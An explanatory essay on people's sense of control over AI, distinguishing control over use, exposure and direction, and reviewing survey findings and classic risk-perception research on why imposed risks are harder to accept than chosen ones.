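# People's sense of control over AI, and how it shapes trust and acceptance

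## Three kinds of control a person can have over AI

People's sense of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is how much they believe they can decide what AI does in their lives. Psychologists, political scientists and sociologists study it because it may affect whether people trust the technology and whether they think others should be allowed to use it. There are several kinds of control, and a person can have a lot of one and none of another. For example, almost anyone with a phone can choose whether to open a chatbot, but very few people can influence how a bank's software handles their application or what the next generation of AI systems will be able to do.

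A person has *control over use* when they can decide whether and how they use an AI tool. For example, an accounts clerk at a building-supplies firm might choose to use a chatbot to draft letters to customers who pay late. She might reread every draft, throw out about half, and on some days not use the chatbot at all.

The clerk applies for a car loan. The bank uses an AI system to estimate every applicant's risk of default, and the system turns her down. She did not choose the system, she does not know which facts counted against her, and the rejection letter offers no way to request a human review. She lacks *control over exposure*, which is a person's ability to decide whether others, such as employers, banks or public offices, use AI on them, and to refuse or contest it. She can still try a bank where a loan officer reads the forms. But if every bank within reach uses similar software,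 refusing the screening means going without the loan.

*Control over direction* means having a say in which AI systems are built, how fast and by whom. In July 2026, the clerk reads that Google has started work on Gemini 4, its next-generation AI model (Prokerala, *Gemini app now has 950 million monthly active users*, 2026). By the end of October, a version of that model, Gemini 4 Carbon, is out and at the top of one AI index (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Nobody asked her about any of this. She can vote, write to her representative or stop using Google's products, but each of these has very little effect.

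Her skill with the chatbot doesn't help her at the bank, and a paid subscription wouldn't give her a say at the laboratory. Conversely, a union might win its members the right to contest automated decisions about their shifts while the employer still makes them use an AI tool all day. Those workers would have some control over exposure but hardly any over use.

A tool that a person chose to use can also become one imposed on her, even if the software stays the same. This happens to the clerk if her manager orders the whole office to draft with the chatbot and starts counting the drafts. Racing drivers have a similar problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), an essay from a US think tank, opens with Formula 1 drivers who complain that AI now helps determine how their engines deploy power at critical moments. They chose to race and they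 steer the car, but they have less control than they would like. The essay also discusses companies that want to own their data, workers who fear that power is shifting to employers, and the worry that humans might lose control of AI altogether. These are all concerns about control, but a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Perceived and actual control

Whether the clerk has control and whether she thinks she has it are separate matters. Psychologists usually define *actual control* as a difference in odds. A person controls an outcome to the extent that it becomes more or less likely depending on what the person does. With O for the outcome and A for the action, the amount of control is

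P(O given A) − P(O without A).

If the bank reverses 30 of every 100 refusals that customers appeal and none of the others, appealing raises a typical applicant's probability of a reversal by 0.3. If the bank files appeals without reading them, appealing doesn't change that probability, however easy the form is to use.

*Perceived control* is a person's belief that their own choices can change an outcome, whether or not the belief is true. Psychologists have many related terms and scales, such as "locus of control" and "self-efficacy", which *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* treats as descriptions of one underlying phenomenon. An encyclopedia entry, *Control, Perceived*, splits the belief in two. *Contingency* is the belief that the outcome can be controlled at all, and *competence* is the belief that one can control it oneself. The clerk may well think that banks sometimes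 reverse a refusal, but only for people who know how to write a letter of appeal. She then believes in the contingency but doubts her competence, so an hour with an adviser could help. It would not help with Gemini 4, because there she doubts that anything a person like her does would make a difference.

Skinner (1996), in *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, sorted more than 100 terms from this literature, partly by who the agent of control is, what means the agent uses and what end the agent pursues. The agent matters a good deal for AI. One clerk cannot slow a laboratory down, but a legislature might, and she has a small say in choosing it. Her perceived control over the direction of AI therefore depends partly on what she thinks of politics.

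People often feel they have control when they don't. Only about 100 of New York City's 1,000 crosswalk buttons work, CNN reported, but people press the others anyway. Ellen Langer, the Harvard psychologist who pioneered the idea of an "illusion of control", told CNN that taking some action gives people a sense of control and feels better than standing by. Software also has controls that don't work as they appear to, and some are less harmless. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) describes a Facebook setting that seemed to restrict a user's data to "Friends Only" while the company kept sharing the data with outside apps that those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed.

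Fake controls increase people's feeling of control less than researchers first thought. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it came with control settings, whether or not the settings worked. Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues tested this again with 762 US adults, who each browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical slider that only shuffled them, and others had a trivial button or no setting. Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. Only 28% of the people who had it used it, and it had no measurable effect on the rest. In the earlier work, a fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the retest, giving people a setting raised it by about 0.13 of a point, and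 the data were compatible with no effect. These results may not apply to higher-stakes decisions, such as a refused loan.

A person can also have control without perceiving it. For example, the bank's letter might offer a human review on its fourth page, and the clerk might stop reading before then. Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, produced something close to this in a laboratory. They gave healthy young adults bursts of noise together with unpleasant electric shocks. Fifty of them could end a round early by pressing the correct arrow key when a shape appeared on the screen, but had to learn by trial and error which key matched which shape. For another 80, the keys did nothing, although the experimenters had told everybody that a correct press would stop the shocks. The participants rated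 their control five times during the experiment, and a statistical model sorted them into groups with low, medium or rising ratings.

Of the 80 people whose keys did not work, 38 ended up in the medium or rising groups, so nearly half reported some control they did not have. Of the 50 whose keys worked, 8 ended up in the low group. Those eight pressed the right key only about a quarter of the time, while the others with working keys were right more than half the time. The eight had control but never learned to use it, like the clerk who had not read the fourth page.

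Meier and colleagues found that the low group felt more helpless than the others even after accounting for whose keys worked. This doesn't show that believing they had little control made people feel helpless, since people who already feel helpless may rate their control lower, and the low group also received slightly longer shocks. But it is a good reason to distinguish the control people have from the control they believe they have. A reform could give people real means of redress and leave them feeling just as powerless if they don't hear about it or can't work out how to use it.

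### The firms behind the leading systems

People who complain about control over direction usually mention "a few firms", which is close to literal. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, covers five top frontier developers, meaning companies that build the most capable models, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta AI) and SpaceXAI (Grok). ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion users a week, more than 100 million of them paying, according to Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. Google's owner, Alphabet, says that the Gemini app has passed a billion users a month. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* reports that Meta claimed a billion monthly users for Meta AI in 2025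 and has not updated the total since, that Grok had 117 million in March 2026, and that an outside estimate for May put Claude at about 245 million. These figures are hard to compare because the companies count in their own ways, and the same outside estimate gave Gemini 662 million users in a month when Google announced 900 million. On any count, more than a billion people use these tools. New models also arrive quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks them, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon among the releases of November 2026.

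Ownership of the computing hardware is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies, including some of those five. "A few firms" therefore means eight developers and hardware owners in total, with Google and Meta counted once each.

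Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are an exception. Epoch AI found in May that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026. Many come from China and are cheap. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, estimates that cheaper models cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. Open-weight models give the clerk's employer more control over use, because a supplier cannot change or withdraw a model that the firm runs on its own machines. They do not give the clerk more control over her loan, because her bank can download the same model and screen her with it. Open-weight competition lets more companies set the direction of AI, but it does not give her a say.

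### Trust, acceptance and anxiety

*Trust* is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party whom one cannot fully monitor or control. By this definition, people need trust most where they have the least control. The clerk trusts the bank when she hands over her payslips without seeing what happens to them. She needs much less trust in the chatbot because she reads every letter before it goes out and can catch a bad one. So a person may rely on a tool daily and trust it very little.

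*Acceptance* is the judgment that a technology may be used, which is different from using it. The clerk could draft all her letters with a chatbot because her colleagues do, and still think that offices would be better off without it. Her brother might never use one and have no objection to anyone else doing so. Acceptance is also different from putting up with a technology. If the clerk applies to the bank again next year, knowing that the same system will screen her, she may do so only because she needs a car. These ideas are easy to confuse, partly because a long line of research on office software, based on the Technology Acceptance Model, uses "acceptance" to mean something much closer to use.

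Companies have their own reasons to equate use with acceptance. When OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had passed one billion active users, its blog post, as CTV News reported it, added, "As people gain confidence in the technology, they use it more deeply." That may be true of many users, but the total also includes people who use the tool warily, and it would be the same if half of the users disapproved of the company. To find out whether users accept AI or trust the company behind it, researchers have to ask them.

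*AI anxiety* is worry about what AI will do to oneself or to society, as people report it in surveys. It is not a clinical condition. The clerk can be relaxed about the chatbot, worried that it will one day do her whole job, and even more worried about what the laboratories are building. She can also be anxious about a use of AI and still accept it, as people do with surgery.

Does a lack of control lower people's trust in AI and their acceptance of it, and if so, do useful tools make up for it? The common hope that public worry will fade as AI tools get better and easier to use depends on the clerk's good experience with her letters carrying over to the bank's screening system and to companies' decisions about what to build next, neither of which involves the chatbot. Her satisfaction might just as easily be limited to the letters. The people who take up the tools may also be those who were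 comfortable with AI from the start, in which case their satisfaction would be weak evidence of how the tools affect anyone else.

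## How much control people say they have

To test whether a lack of control lowers trust in AI, researchers first have to measure how much control people think they have. Psychologists and political scientists have several scales for this, most of them older than chatbots. The scales measure different beliefs, so a person can score high on one and low on another.

### The main scales

The best-known measure is the *locus of control* scale, which the American psychologist Julian Rotter published in 1966. Locus of control is a person's general belief about what decides how their life goes. People with an internal locus think it depends mostly on what they do, while people with an external locus put more down to luck, fate or powerful others. Rotter gave people pairs of statements and asked which one they agreed with more. Researchers now often use single statements that people rate from "strongly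 disagree" to "strongly agree". Someone who agrees that their plans nearly always work out gets a more internal score, while agreeing with "When I try to do something, fate determines what actually happens" counts toward an external score.

Locus of control is a general expectation about life and doesn't measure any of the three kinds of control over AI. The accounts clerk from the building-supplies firm would probably get a high internal score, because she planned her training, paid for it and found the job she wanted. Neither statement is about banks or software, and one refused loan is unlikely to change her answers much.

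*Self-efficacy* is narrower. Albert Bandura, who introduced the term in 1977, used it to mean a person's belief that they can do what a particular task requires. He distinguished this from the belief that doing the task will bring the desired result, which is roughly the difference between competence and contingency. Researchers who follow Bandura have people rate their confidence in specific tasks, often from 0 to 100. They might ask the clerk, "How confident are you that you can get a chatbot to write a usable letter?" Her answer would measure her sense of control over use. A related scale measures how competent people feel with technology in general, with statements such as "Other people come to me for advice on new technologies."

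In 1991 Icek Ajzen added *perceived behavioral control* to his theory of how people come to act on their intentions. It is a person's belief about how easy or hard a given behavior would be for them, and a typical item is "Whether or not I appeal is completely up to me." Ajzen derived it from more specific beliefs about what might help or get in the way:

perceived behavioral control ∝ Σ cᵢ pᵢ

Here cᵢ is how likely the person thinks it is that circumstance i will be present, and pᵢ is how much that circumstance would help (positive) or hinder (negative). Suppose the clerk thinks it 90% likely that the bank's letter gives no phone number, which would make appealing much harder (−3), and 50% likely that a colleague will help her write the appeal, which would make it easier (+2). The sum is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.5 × 2 = −1.7, so she expects circumstances to make appealing harder overall. For drafting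 letters with the chatbot, the sum would be well above zero. The measure can capture control over use or control over exposure, depending on the behavior the researcher picks. It is harder to apply to control over the direction of AI because the researcher has to name something the clerk could do about it.

Political scientists have a better tool for that, the distinction between internal and external political efficacy. *Internal political efficacy* is the belief that one can understand politics and take part in it, and a researcher might measure it with "I have a good understanding of the important political issues." *External political efficacy* is the belief that institutions respond to people like oneself. A long-running US item is "People like me don't have any say about what the government does." The European Social Survey asks how far a country's political system "allows people like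 you to have a say in what the government does." The clerk has high internal efficacy because she follows the news and could explain the arguments about regulating AI, but her external efficacy is low because she doubts anyone in government would act on her opinion.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a study of how people react when governments use AI, measures something close to external efficacy. Its 1,198 participants considered tax, welfare and bail decisions. Their average agreement with the statement "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control" was 5.07 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). People who agreed might have had in mind a bank's credit model or a tax office that uses no software, so the statement measures a broader feeling of powerlessness than the kind AI causes.

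The *sense of agency* is the moment-to-moment feeling of causing something. Experimenters often ask people to rate it directly, but they also measure it through time perception. In a 2002 experiment, Patrick Haggard and colleagues had people press a key that sounded a tone a quarter of a second later, then say when each event had happened. People perceived the key press and the tone as closer together than they really were. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, the two events seemed further apart. Many researchers take the shortened interval as a sign of agency, although some think it occurs whenever people believe that one event caused another.

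A clerk has a strong sense of agency when she types a letter herself. That sense may weaken if software finishes her sentences before she has decided how to end them. She can still switch the software off whenever she likes, so her control over its use has not changed, but the work feels less like hers.

General beliefs about control change much less in a single sitting. *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control* (2025) measured locus of control before and after a writing task, with and without AI. The average change was 0.027 points toward an internal locus, less than a tenth of the standard deviation of 0.35, and the group without AI did not differ significantly from the groups with it. In an exploratory analysis, employed participants shifted slightly toward an internal locus and unemployed participants slightly toward an external one.

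Researchers can also write survey items about a single product. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), people who had just used an AI agent rated the statement "I believe I can control my personal information provided to this AI agent." The same survey included a general statement, "I control what happens to me by making choices in my best interest." A person could easily agree with the general statement and reject the one about the agent.

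### Pew's questions about control over AI

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center, a US public opinion research organization that takes no policy positions, surveyed 5,023 American adults. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam et al., 2025) reports that 57% thought they had "not too much" or no control "in whether artificial intelligence (AI) is used in their lives", 30% thought they had some, and 13% thought they had a great deal or quite a bit. Asked about *how* AI is used in their lives, 61% said they would like more control, 17% were comfortable with what they had, and 21% were not sure.

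The answers vary a good deal by age and somewhat by education. The table's last column gives the share who said they interact with AI several times a day or more.

| Group | Little or no control | A great deal or quite a bit | Would like more | Interact with AI several times a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 57% | 13% | 61% | 31% |
| Ages 18–29 | 42% | 21% | 59% | 33% |
| Ages 30–49 | 50% | 15% | 60% | 37% |
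| Ages 50–64 | 61% | 8% | 66% | 30% |
| Ages 65 and over | 74% | 6% | 59% | 19% |
| Postgraduate degree | 62% | 9% | 69% | 46% |
| College degree | 58% | 9% | 67% | 39% |
| Some college | 56% | 13% | 65% | 30% |
| High school or less | 54% | 16% | 51% | 20% |

Groups that use AI more do not always feel more in control of it. Use and sense of control roughly match across age groups, with people over 65 using AI least and feeling the least control, but they do not match across education levels. People with postgraduate degrees are more than twice as likely as those with a high school diploma or less to interact with AI several times a day, but they are also more likely to feel they have little or no control (62% against 54%). That gap is modest but larger than the sampling error of about five points on the difference. One possible reason is that people with more education know more about where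 others use AI on them, but Pew did not ask about this.

Some people who don't ask for more control over AI are unsure, rather than content with what they have. Among people over 65, 59% would like more control, the same share as among people under 30. But 32% of the older group were unsure and 7% were comfortable with the control they have, compared with 12% and 29% of the younger group. The pattern is similar among people with a high school education or less, 31% of whom were unsure.

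White adults were more likely to report little or no control (63%) than Hispanic (47%), Black (45%) or Asian adults (40%). The share was the same for men and women, and Republicans and Democrats differed by two points.

Pew had asked 5,410 adults the same questions in August 2024, along with a sample of AI experts. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the two groups. Among the public, 59% reported little or no control, a share that barely changed over the following ten months. The share who wanted more control rose from 55% to 61%. Most of that rise matches a fall in the share who were unsure, from 26% to 21%, so it may reflect people forming an opinion more than people changing one.

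The experts felt more in control than the public did, but the gap was smaller than one might expect, given that 98% of the experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public at the time. Pew Research Center found that 46% of the experts felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and 57% wanted more control, slightly above the public's 55%. Experts at universities were more likely to want more control than those at private companies (61% against 50%), although the two groups reported having almost the same amount. Knowing how AI works evidently doesn't remove the feeling of having little control, probably because an expert applying for a loan is in much the same position as anyone else.

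Pew's questions are mainly about control over exposure to AI. The phrase "whether AI is used in their lives" covers a bank's screening system as well as a chatbot, which anybody can decline to open. Pew also introduced its 2024 results by mentioning how hard it can be to opt out of AI. But the wording is loose enough that two people with equally little say over their bank's use of AI could give different answers if one was thinking of the bank and the other of the assistant on their phone.

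In June 2026, Pew asked people how much say they had over whether a doctor or other healthcare provider used AI in their care. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don’t think they have a say whether AI is used* reports that 53% thought they had little or none, 17% thought they had a great deal or quite a bit, and 14% were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure, 62% thought they had little or no say. Of all respondents, 63% wanted more say. Patients can ask their doctor about AI in person, but Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) points out that many are uncertain whether their providers use it, which makes it hard to refuse.

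Not everyone can choose whether to use AI, either. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults, in which 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. The researchers recruited people through online panels instead of drawing a random sample, so the figure is less dependable than Pew's, but it suggests that a large minority of workers no longer have a free choice.

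### Questions about the direction of AI

None of these questions covers which systems companies build, or how fast. When pollsters do ask about these decisions, they usually ask who should make them, not how much say respondents think they have. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans who should determine the development of human-expert-level AI and of AI that surpasses humans. International scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations ranked highest for both, and the companies that develop AI ranked fourth. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

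Most respondents nevertheless believed that someone would build superhuman AI, and many evidently doubt that anyone will stop it. This is the survey's closest measure of perceived control over AI's direction, though it concerns contingency more than competence. Because the sponsor wants stricter rules, support for a pause may depend partly on how the sponsor described the options, and other pollsters might get a lower figure.

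In an open-ended question, Pew asked the 57% of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high for their main reason. Of these, 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI, which is about one in ten of all adults. One man in his sixties wrote about society's control rather than his own: "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI."

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a Swiss survey, one from before the boom and one from after it. The survey asked how much of decisions such as medical diagnosis, hiring and the release of prisoners people would leave to AI. After the boom, far fewer people wanted AI to decide with humans stepping in only when necessary, except in hiring, where support for that arrangement rose from 17.7% to 20.1%. These answers show how people want particular decisions made, which concerns their exposure to AI. To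 measure how much say people feel they have over AI's direction, European researchers mostly have to rely on general questions about political efficacy, like the one in the European Social Survey, which don't mention AI.

### Human control and personal control

The most prominent recent figures about control come from an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll of 2,140 US adults, conducted September 24–28, 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. The share who said "too quickly" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. The 64% figure is close to the 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, from a February survey.

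About eight in ten also said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties. This is different from wanting more control over AI themselves. AI is under *human control* if some person can direct, correct or stop it. That person might be an engineer, an executive or a general, and is very unlikely to be the clerk. If a laboratory's models always did exactly what its managers wanted, they would be under human control, but the clerk would have no more influence over them than before.

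Similarly, if the bank requires a loan officer to approve every refusal, the screening system is under human control. But the clerk gains some control herself only if she can reach the officer, and if the officer reads her appeal and can overturn the decision. She may also keep her own control when human control is lost. If a laboratory lost control of a powerful model, she could still decide every evening whether to open her chatbot, at least for a while.

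Many people want a human in charge of decisions about them. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on loans, hiring or parole without supervision, and between 45% and 54% would not use it for such decisions at all. Even people who like AI tend to prefer it in a supporting role. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed a group in which 62% viewed AI positively and 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. They trusted teams of humans and AI (3.43 on average) about as much as human workers (3.41), and AI agents working alone less (3.02). Their average desire for AI to take the lead was 2.65. People may prefer a human in the lead because they expect to be able to reason with one, or only because they expect fewer mistakes. The survey questions can't distinguish between these reasons.

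Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which carries the Associated Press's story on the poll, includes an interview that shows the difference. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, said he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the *Terminator* films, in which machines turn on humans, and then added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A law that kept AI under human control might settle his worry about machines turning on humans, but it wouldn't protect his job, because a freight company would have full control of the trucks that replaced him.

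Many people fear what other people will do with AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published a week before the AP-NORC results, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a possible threat to human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans were "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm". Keeping AI under human control would not prevent that, because the people controlling it would be the ones causing the harm. When the opinion researcher behind the Foundation for American Innovation essay asked voters whether economic disruption or AI escaping human control worried them more, they leaned toward economic disruption.

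The AP-NORC poll also asked which party would do a better job of handling AI. Of those surveyed, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% said neither could be trusted to do it well. For that 39%, voting offers little control over the direction of AI.

### Feeling powerless and being comfortable with AI in charge

A survey of 1,150 US adults in the spring of 2021 suggests that people who feel less in control of their lives are less uneasy about AI. The survey described AI agents as smart computers that act on their own decisions. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would be with such an agent managing such things as supermarkets, sewage plants, surgical teams, and decisions about hiring, pay and firing. They also answered six items on locus of control, adapted from Rotter's scale.

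People with a stronger internal locus of control were less comfortable with AI in charge in every domain except personal assistance, the role in which AI has the least power over anybody. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for age, gender, income, education, race and employment. They suggested that people who already feel powerless have less to give up to a machine than people who are used to deciding things for themselves.

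By contrast, people who felt more competent with technology were more comfortable with AI in charge. The clerk, who scores high on both scales, would feel pulled in both directions. Researchers who measured "control" with only one of these scales would reach opposite conclusions depending on which they chose.

*AI as a boss?* (Mays, Lei and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 2,254 Americans and found that comfort with AI as a peer was separate from comfort with AI as a superior. People with a strong internal locus of control, who believe they largely determine what happens to them, were more uncomfortable with AI in powerful roles than with AI as a peer. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study, found a similar pattern in how people use AI. Participants who experienced the world as chaotic tended to use AI with fewer limits and in more sensitive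 parts of their lives. One participant, Angela, had lost people she used to rely on, and said one of them "used to be my ChatGPT".

These effects are not large. In the survey of 1,150, locus of control, technological competence and openness to innovation together explained an extra 5% to 7% of the differences in comfort. Comfort was also low overall, averaging 2.82 for jobs that are easier to automate and about 2.3 for the rest, where 3 is the midpoint. People with a weak internal locus were therefore usually less uncomfortable with AI in charge, rather than enthusiastic about it. The survey also took place more than a year before ChatGPT came out, when few people had used anything like the agents it described.

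In Pew's 2025 data, groups that feel less control over AI are not always more worried about it. People over 65 feel the least control of any age group, and 56% of them are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 47% of people under 30. But people with postgraduate degrees are more likely than those with a high school education or less to say they have little or no control, and less likely to be more concerned than excited (43% against 54%). These are group averages, so they can't show whether the individuals who feel powerless are the ones who worry. Other differences between the groups, such as income, job security and how useful AI is at work, may matter more than control.

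## Why imposed risks are harder to accept than chosen ones

Pew's figures can't show whether a lack of control makes AI less acceptable, but researchers have studied the same question for other technologies since the 1960s. Their best-known finding is that people accept much larger risks from things they choose to do than from things others impose on them. If that holds for AI, the clerk should find the bank's screening software harder to accept than her chatbot, even if both are equally likely to harm her.

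### Starr's accident statistics

The finding that imposed risks are harder to accept than chosen ones comes from Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who wanted to know how safe a technology has to be before the public will accept it. He studied the risks people were already living with instead of asking them. His 1969 paper *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* argued that society reaches an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes by trial, error and later correction. When a technology kills too many people for what it offers, people stop using it or make it safer, so the death rates that remain should show roughly what they will accept. Researchers call this the method of revealed preferences.

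Starr estimated the death rate of several activities and their benefit to each person in dollars, and compared the two. He kept voluntary activities, such as skiing, apart from involuntary ones, such as living with electric power. He concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones that brought the same benefit. He also concluded that the acceptable risk, R, rises with about the cube of the benefit, B:

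R ∝ B³

Suppose people accept one death a year per million users from an imposed technology that is worth $100 a year to each of them. Under the cube rule, they would accept 8 deaths per million if it were worth $200, and 1,000 if it were worth $1,000. They would also accept about 1,000 deaths per million from a chosen activity worth only $100, because people accept about a thousand times more risk from chosen activities. So an imposed technology has to be worth about ten times as much as a chosen one before people accept the same risk from it. Starr counted only deaths, so his numbers don't apply directly to loans. By analogy, the bank's software would have to benefit the clerk far more than the chatbot does for the clerk to accept the same risk from it.

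Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's own data and got different results. Acceptable risk rose with the benefit raised to a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would then raise the acceptable risk about 3.5 times for a chosen activity and 64 times for an imposed one, so the ratio between them would change with the benefit. If people accepted 1,000 times as much risk from chosen activities at some level of benefit, they would accept about 54 times as much at twice that benefit and 3 times as much at four times. Beyond about five times the original benefit, they would accept more risk from imposed technologies than from chosen ones.

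Otway and Cohen did not believe these curves either, because they thought the data were too thin to support any. Starr had only four involuntary activities. He had no benefit estimate for natural hazards, so he placed them arbitrarily. The other three were electric power, commercial aviation and motor vehicles, and many people who drive or fly have some choice about it.

A single estimate could also change the result. Starr valued the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, based on how much the economy might shrink without it. Otway and Cohen pointed out that the entire output of the US electricity, gas and sanitation industries came to only about $100 per person. Under the cube rule, a tenfold change in the benefit changes the acceptable risk a thousandfold, so using the lower estimate would be enough to close the whole gap between voluntary and involuntary risks for electricity.

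Part of the evidence for the cube rule came from mining, where more dangerous jobs paid more. Otway and Cohen objected that most of a miner's wage pays for the work, not the danger. They subtracted $2.00 an hour for basic services, and the rest rose roughly in a straight line with the risk. If one mine pays $2.50 an hour and another pays $3.00, the total wage is 20% higher at the second, which under the cube rule means 73% more risk. But the extra pay for danger doubles from $0.50 to $1.00, so a straight-line rule predicts twice the risk. Larger coal mines also tended to pay more than smaller ones despite having fewer accidents, so danger was clearly not the only influence on wages.

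A more basic problem is that the method counts whatever people live with as something they have accepted. That works only if they know the risks and have alternatives. People act on the risks they perceive, often with poor information, and accident records don't show what they believed at the time. If the clerk applied again only because she needed a car, the method would still count her as accepting the bank's software.

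Starr had attached caveats to his numbers that other writers often left out. Otway and Cohen agreed with him that personal control and the possibility of avoiding a risk seem to matter for acceptance, but they didn't think anyone could calculate how much from these data.

### Asking people to rate risks

In a 1978 study led by Baruch Fischhoff, and in several that followed, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, surgery, bicycles and food preservatives. According to *Rating the Risks*, an account of this research, participants ordered the items from least to most risky, gave the least risky a 10, and rated the others in proportion, so an item rated 200 was judged 20 times as risky as the least risky one. They also rated each item on nine characteristics, such as whether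 people face the risk voluntarily, how much control they have over it, how well known it is, how much dread it evokes and whether it could kill many people at once.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, report that people thought most activities were riskier than they should be. This undermines Starr's assumption that society has already found the right balance between risk and benefit. The studies supported his claim that people tolerate higher risks from activities they see as highly beneficial. But voluntariness was only one of several characteristics that seemed to affect how much risk people would tolerate, along with familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe.

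Participants rated the risks of nuclear power at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic, including being involuntary, uncontrollable, unknown and catastrophic. They rated X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more voluntary, more familiar and less dreaded. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while members of a business and professional club ranked it eighth. Experts considered nuclear power much less risky than the lay groups did, and their ratings closely followed the number of deaths each item caused per year.

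Lay people were considering more than yearly deaths. When asked how many people nuclear power would kill in a disastrous year, almost 40% of respondents gave a number above 10,000. An official reactor safety study had estimated 3,300 prompt deaths from the worst credible accident.

Many of the ratings were correlated, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many ratings, and found two. The *dread* factor is how strongly a risk evokes dread, and the *unknown* factor is how poorly people understand it. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Slovic's widely cited 1987 summary put lack of control and involuntariness in the dread factor, but involuntariness is also linked to the unknown factor, since people in these studies tended to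 see voluntary risks as better known.

This overlap makes it hard to tell whether people object to the lack of choice itself. *Facts and Fears* (2009), a blog post about the research, points out that many involuntary hazards, such as nuclear power and terrorism, are potentially catastrophic, so people may mainly be objecting to the catastrophe. An objection to involuntary risk can also be an objection to unfairness. Otway and Thomas argued in 1982 that disputes about risk were really about whether the institutions making the decisions were legitimate and who got the benefits and the hazards. Slovic and his coauthors replied that knowing how people think about risk is still useful for policy, even if it can't resolve every question. The clerk might resent the bank's software because she had no say in it, or because she suspects that it turns down people from her part of town more often.

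### Averages and individuals

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg also objected that the factors explain much less of individual people's judgments than of group averages. The early studies averaged everyone's ratings of each hazard, such as nuclear power or bicycles, and found that hazards with a higher average for dread also had a higher average for risk. This doesn't show whether a person who dreads nuclear power more than her neighbor does also thinks it is riskier.

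Slovic and colleagues correlated 95 lay people's ratings of the risk of each of 30 hazards with their ratings of its characteristics. Six of the nine characteristics, including voluntariness and control, had almost no relationship with perceived risk. The strongest correlation among the six was −0.32, for pesticides, which people tended to rate as riskier if they saw exposure as less voluntary. That accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how risky people thought pesticides were. Dread was somewhat more closely related to perceived risk, with a correlation of at least 0.2 for 13 of the hazards, and the severity of the consequences reached that level for 22.

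Even the link between how risky people think something is and how much they want the risk reduced was weaker across individuals than across hazards. The correlation was 0.81 across hazards but averaged 0.43 across people, so perceived risk accounted for about two-thirds of the variation between hazards and less than a fifth of the variation between people.

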